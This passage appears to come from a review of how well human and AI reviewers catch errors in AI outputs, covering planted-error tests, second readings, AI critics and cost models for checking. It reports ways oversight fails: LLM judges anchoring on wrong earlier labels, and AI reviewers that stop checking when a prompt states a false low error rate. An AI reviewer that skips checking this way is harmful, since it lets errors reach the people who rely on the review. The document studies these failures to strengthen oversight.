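A team can measure its reviewers' miss rate by slipping in candidates with known faults. No other practice here directly measures attention during normal work.

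The false scores in the *EduPanel* experiment were planted errors of this kind. Twenty-six were usable, each at least two points away from the judge's original score. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the accurate ones. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off, even though they had already rated the same videos themselves.

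The choice of planted errors affects the result. Dong and colleagues dropped eight of their original 34 because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. This made the test fairer to the experts, but the remaining errors are probably easier to spot than many natural ones. If reviewers will see only outputs that pass a filter, the planted errors should also be ones the filter passes. Otherwise the test measures how well reviewers catch errors that would never reach them.

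Measuring one person's miss rate takes many planted errors. A reviewer who misses three of 30 has an observed miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could be from about 2% to 27%. Thirty planted errors would add 13% to the reading in the running example, and someone has to remove them afterwards. Pooling several reviewers' results gives a more precise average but hides the differences between them.

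Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when a filter lets few real errors through. *EduPanel* cannot show whether they do, because its experts did not know that errors had been planted.

### Adding an independent second reading

As with LLM judges, the value of adding a second human reader depends on how much the two readers' mistakes differ. The best evidence comes from the Google DeepMind fact-checking task. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five people was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time, so people evidently find the same sentences difficult.

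When a filter requires two approvals, the second reviewer needs to read only the candidates the first accepted. In the running example, the first reviewer accepts 38 good candidates and 19 bad ones. If a second reviewer with the same error rates reads these 57 and makes mistakes independently of the first, about 36 good candidates and two bad ones remain. If the two reviewers' mistakes on bad candidates instead had a correlation of 0.39, the figure for Kohli's LLM judges, about nine bad ones would remain.

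At the prices used earlier, the second reading costs 114 in time and about 190 in lost good candidates, and it prevents 5,200 in harm even with the correlated mistakes. A second reading of accepted outputs is therefore worth far more than it costs when errors are expensive.

The second reader, whether a person or an AI, should not see the first verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test on industry data in which LLM judges saw wrong labels from an earlier evaluation. The labels prevented 48% of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made and turned 10% of their correct judgments into wrong ones. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the labels reduced the total effect, so it is safer to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

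### Requiring a reason before acceptance

A required reason would make accepting an output more work, and could force the reviewer to look at the part that justifies approval.

In the closest experiment, Beck and colleagues tested the opposite rule. Requiring extra work for each rejection made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. By the same logic, making people justify each acceptance should lead them to accept fewer outputs of both kinds, but the experiment did not test this. Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a chance at a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference.

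People can complete a mandatory approval step without thinking about what they are approving. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, a system that uses language models to help researchers write literature reviews. It stops at three checkpoints, where the user must approve the search strategy, choose the papers and approve the final report, but one click is enough to pass each checkpoint.

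After using the system for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average was 3.02 out of 5, and 35% gave a 4 or 5. The ratings measure attitudes rather than behaviour, and some people may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three checkpoints. But the ratings show that many people can use a system with compulsory checks and still see little need for checking.

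Islam and colleagues suggest making people open a cited source or confirm specific claims at the stages where an error would do the most harm. They cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing people to think before relying on an AI reduced over-reliance, although people liked those interfaces less.

The cost is modest if the rule applies only to acceptances. In the running example, the reviewer would write 57 reasons. If each took as long as a review, the total cost would be 114. The rule would recover that cost by preventing one escaped error in every four such batches, provided it didn't make the reviewer reject many more good candidates.

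### Showing alleged errors instead of a score

A reviewer who sees only a low score knows that something may be wrong but not where to look. An alleged error, like those OSVerify collects, gives the reviewer a specific step to check.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker of this kind for published AI papers. It uses GPT-5 once to find objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or calculations, and again to remove false alarms. Team members reviewed 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%, so a reader would check about 1.2 flags for each real mistake. The 83.2% may be somewhat high, because the reviewers were checking their own system and saw its allegation before judging each case.

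Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers to estimate how many mistakes the checker fails to flag. The checker found 60% of them. A reviewer who checks only the flagged passages would miss the other 40%, however carefully they examine them.

The next table shows how this could affect different reviewers. It assumes that they confirm every real error the checker flags, and that their chance of missing an error on their own doesn't depend on whether the checker misses it.

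| Errors the reviewer finds alone | Reviewer checks only the flags | Reviewer checks the flags and reads the rest as usual |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% |

A weak reviewer gains even by checking nothing but the flags, while a strong one would do worse than with no checker at all.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares the same two strategies in a simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 25. When the AI flagged every detectable error, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because the simulation includes errors that the AI cannot detect.

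The unflagged errors are also not a random sample. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI tool caught 71, and all the tools together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, and a reviewer would have had to find them unaided even with every tool's results combined. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also increase as tools were added.

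AI systems may also direct attention toward small faults. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared human and AI comments on research papers and found that people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from AAAI-26, an AI conference that added AI reviews to the human ones. In that survey, 49.4% of respondents thought the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality, but found them more likely to overemphasise minor issues.

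### Do people catch more with AI critiques?

People working with an AI critic probably catch more errors than people working alone, but they may add little to what the critic finds. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than paid contractors did, and the contractors made more comments with AI help than without it. However, according to Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' summary of the results, people using CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

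In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people correctly judged a small model's answers to mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam 53% of the time, and its critiques of answers 56% of the time. On an English test with a larger model, judging critiques took about 15 minutes, compared with 22 for answering the questions unaided. The time saved is useful, but 56% accuracy would be poor for a final check.

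In the fact-checking experiments, dividing the work between the AI and people was more accurate than using the AI alone. On its own, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the majority verdict of unaided people replaced the AI's verdict on sentences where it was unsure, and to 91.3% when the people could see the AI's evidence. This approach depends on the AI being less confident about the sentences it is more likely to get wrong.

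The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, unaided people were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and showing people the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A team that finds AI assistance useful for new reviewers should therefore test it again once those reviewers have gained experience.

These results suggest that it is better for reviewers to read the output and record their own doubts before they see the possible errors the AI flagged. The flags would come with the relevant passages and sources but no overall score. No experiment here tested that exact sequence. It takes longer than checking only the flags, but it gives reviewers a chance to find errors the AI missed.

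### How much checking is worthwhile?

All of these practices take time, and if errors are rare enough, even a basic check may cost more than it saves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example with a one-page financial brief that contains nine figures. Checking a figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27. An error that reaches the client costs ten hours, or 600 minutes. If a share *q* of briefs contains an error and a full check always finds it, checking pays when

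600*q* > 27, or *q* > 4.5%.

If the check finds only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 9%. Checking is still clearly worthwhile in the running example, where 83% of the candidates that reach the reviewer are bad. A third of the candidates that the first reviewer accepts are bad, so a second full check would be worthwhile too.

Lijo also considers a reviewer who can stop at any point. Suppose it takes *κ* minutes on average to find an error that is there, *R* minutes to repair it and *c* minutes to deal with it if it escapes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error is above

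*κ*/(*c* − *R*).

With values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the chance of an escaped error is 0.85%. A reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on a draft with a 30% chance of an error and 12 minutes on one with a 10% chance, which would leave both with that same chance of an escaped error. In this model, a better AI saves checking time but does not reduce escaped errors until it is good enough to need no checking. The result assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate and considers the consequences of escaped errors.

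Lijo tested the example with nine figures on AI reviewers, all using Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the costs written into the prompt. They nearly always checked either all the figures or none. When the stated error rate was 2%, about three in four checked none. When it was 5%, 54% of the reviewers checked every figure, and at 10% or more, all of them did.

In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewers that the rate was 3%. Of these 40 reviewers, 29 checked nothing, and wrong figures survived in 22.5% of the briefs. None survived when reviewers knew the true rate. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Of 40 reviewers told to treat the stated rate as unverified, 26 called it unverified but still checked nothing.

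Lijo stresses that this is not direct evidence about people. But in a pipeline that uses an AI as its second reader, an outdated error rate in the prompt could stop the AI from checking at all.

A team therefore needs a measured error rate before it stops checking. By the rule of three, if about 67 checked drafts contain no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. Lijo's drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its rate below about 2.1%. At these prices, a team could skip the review for briefs of that kind as long as it kept the same model.
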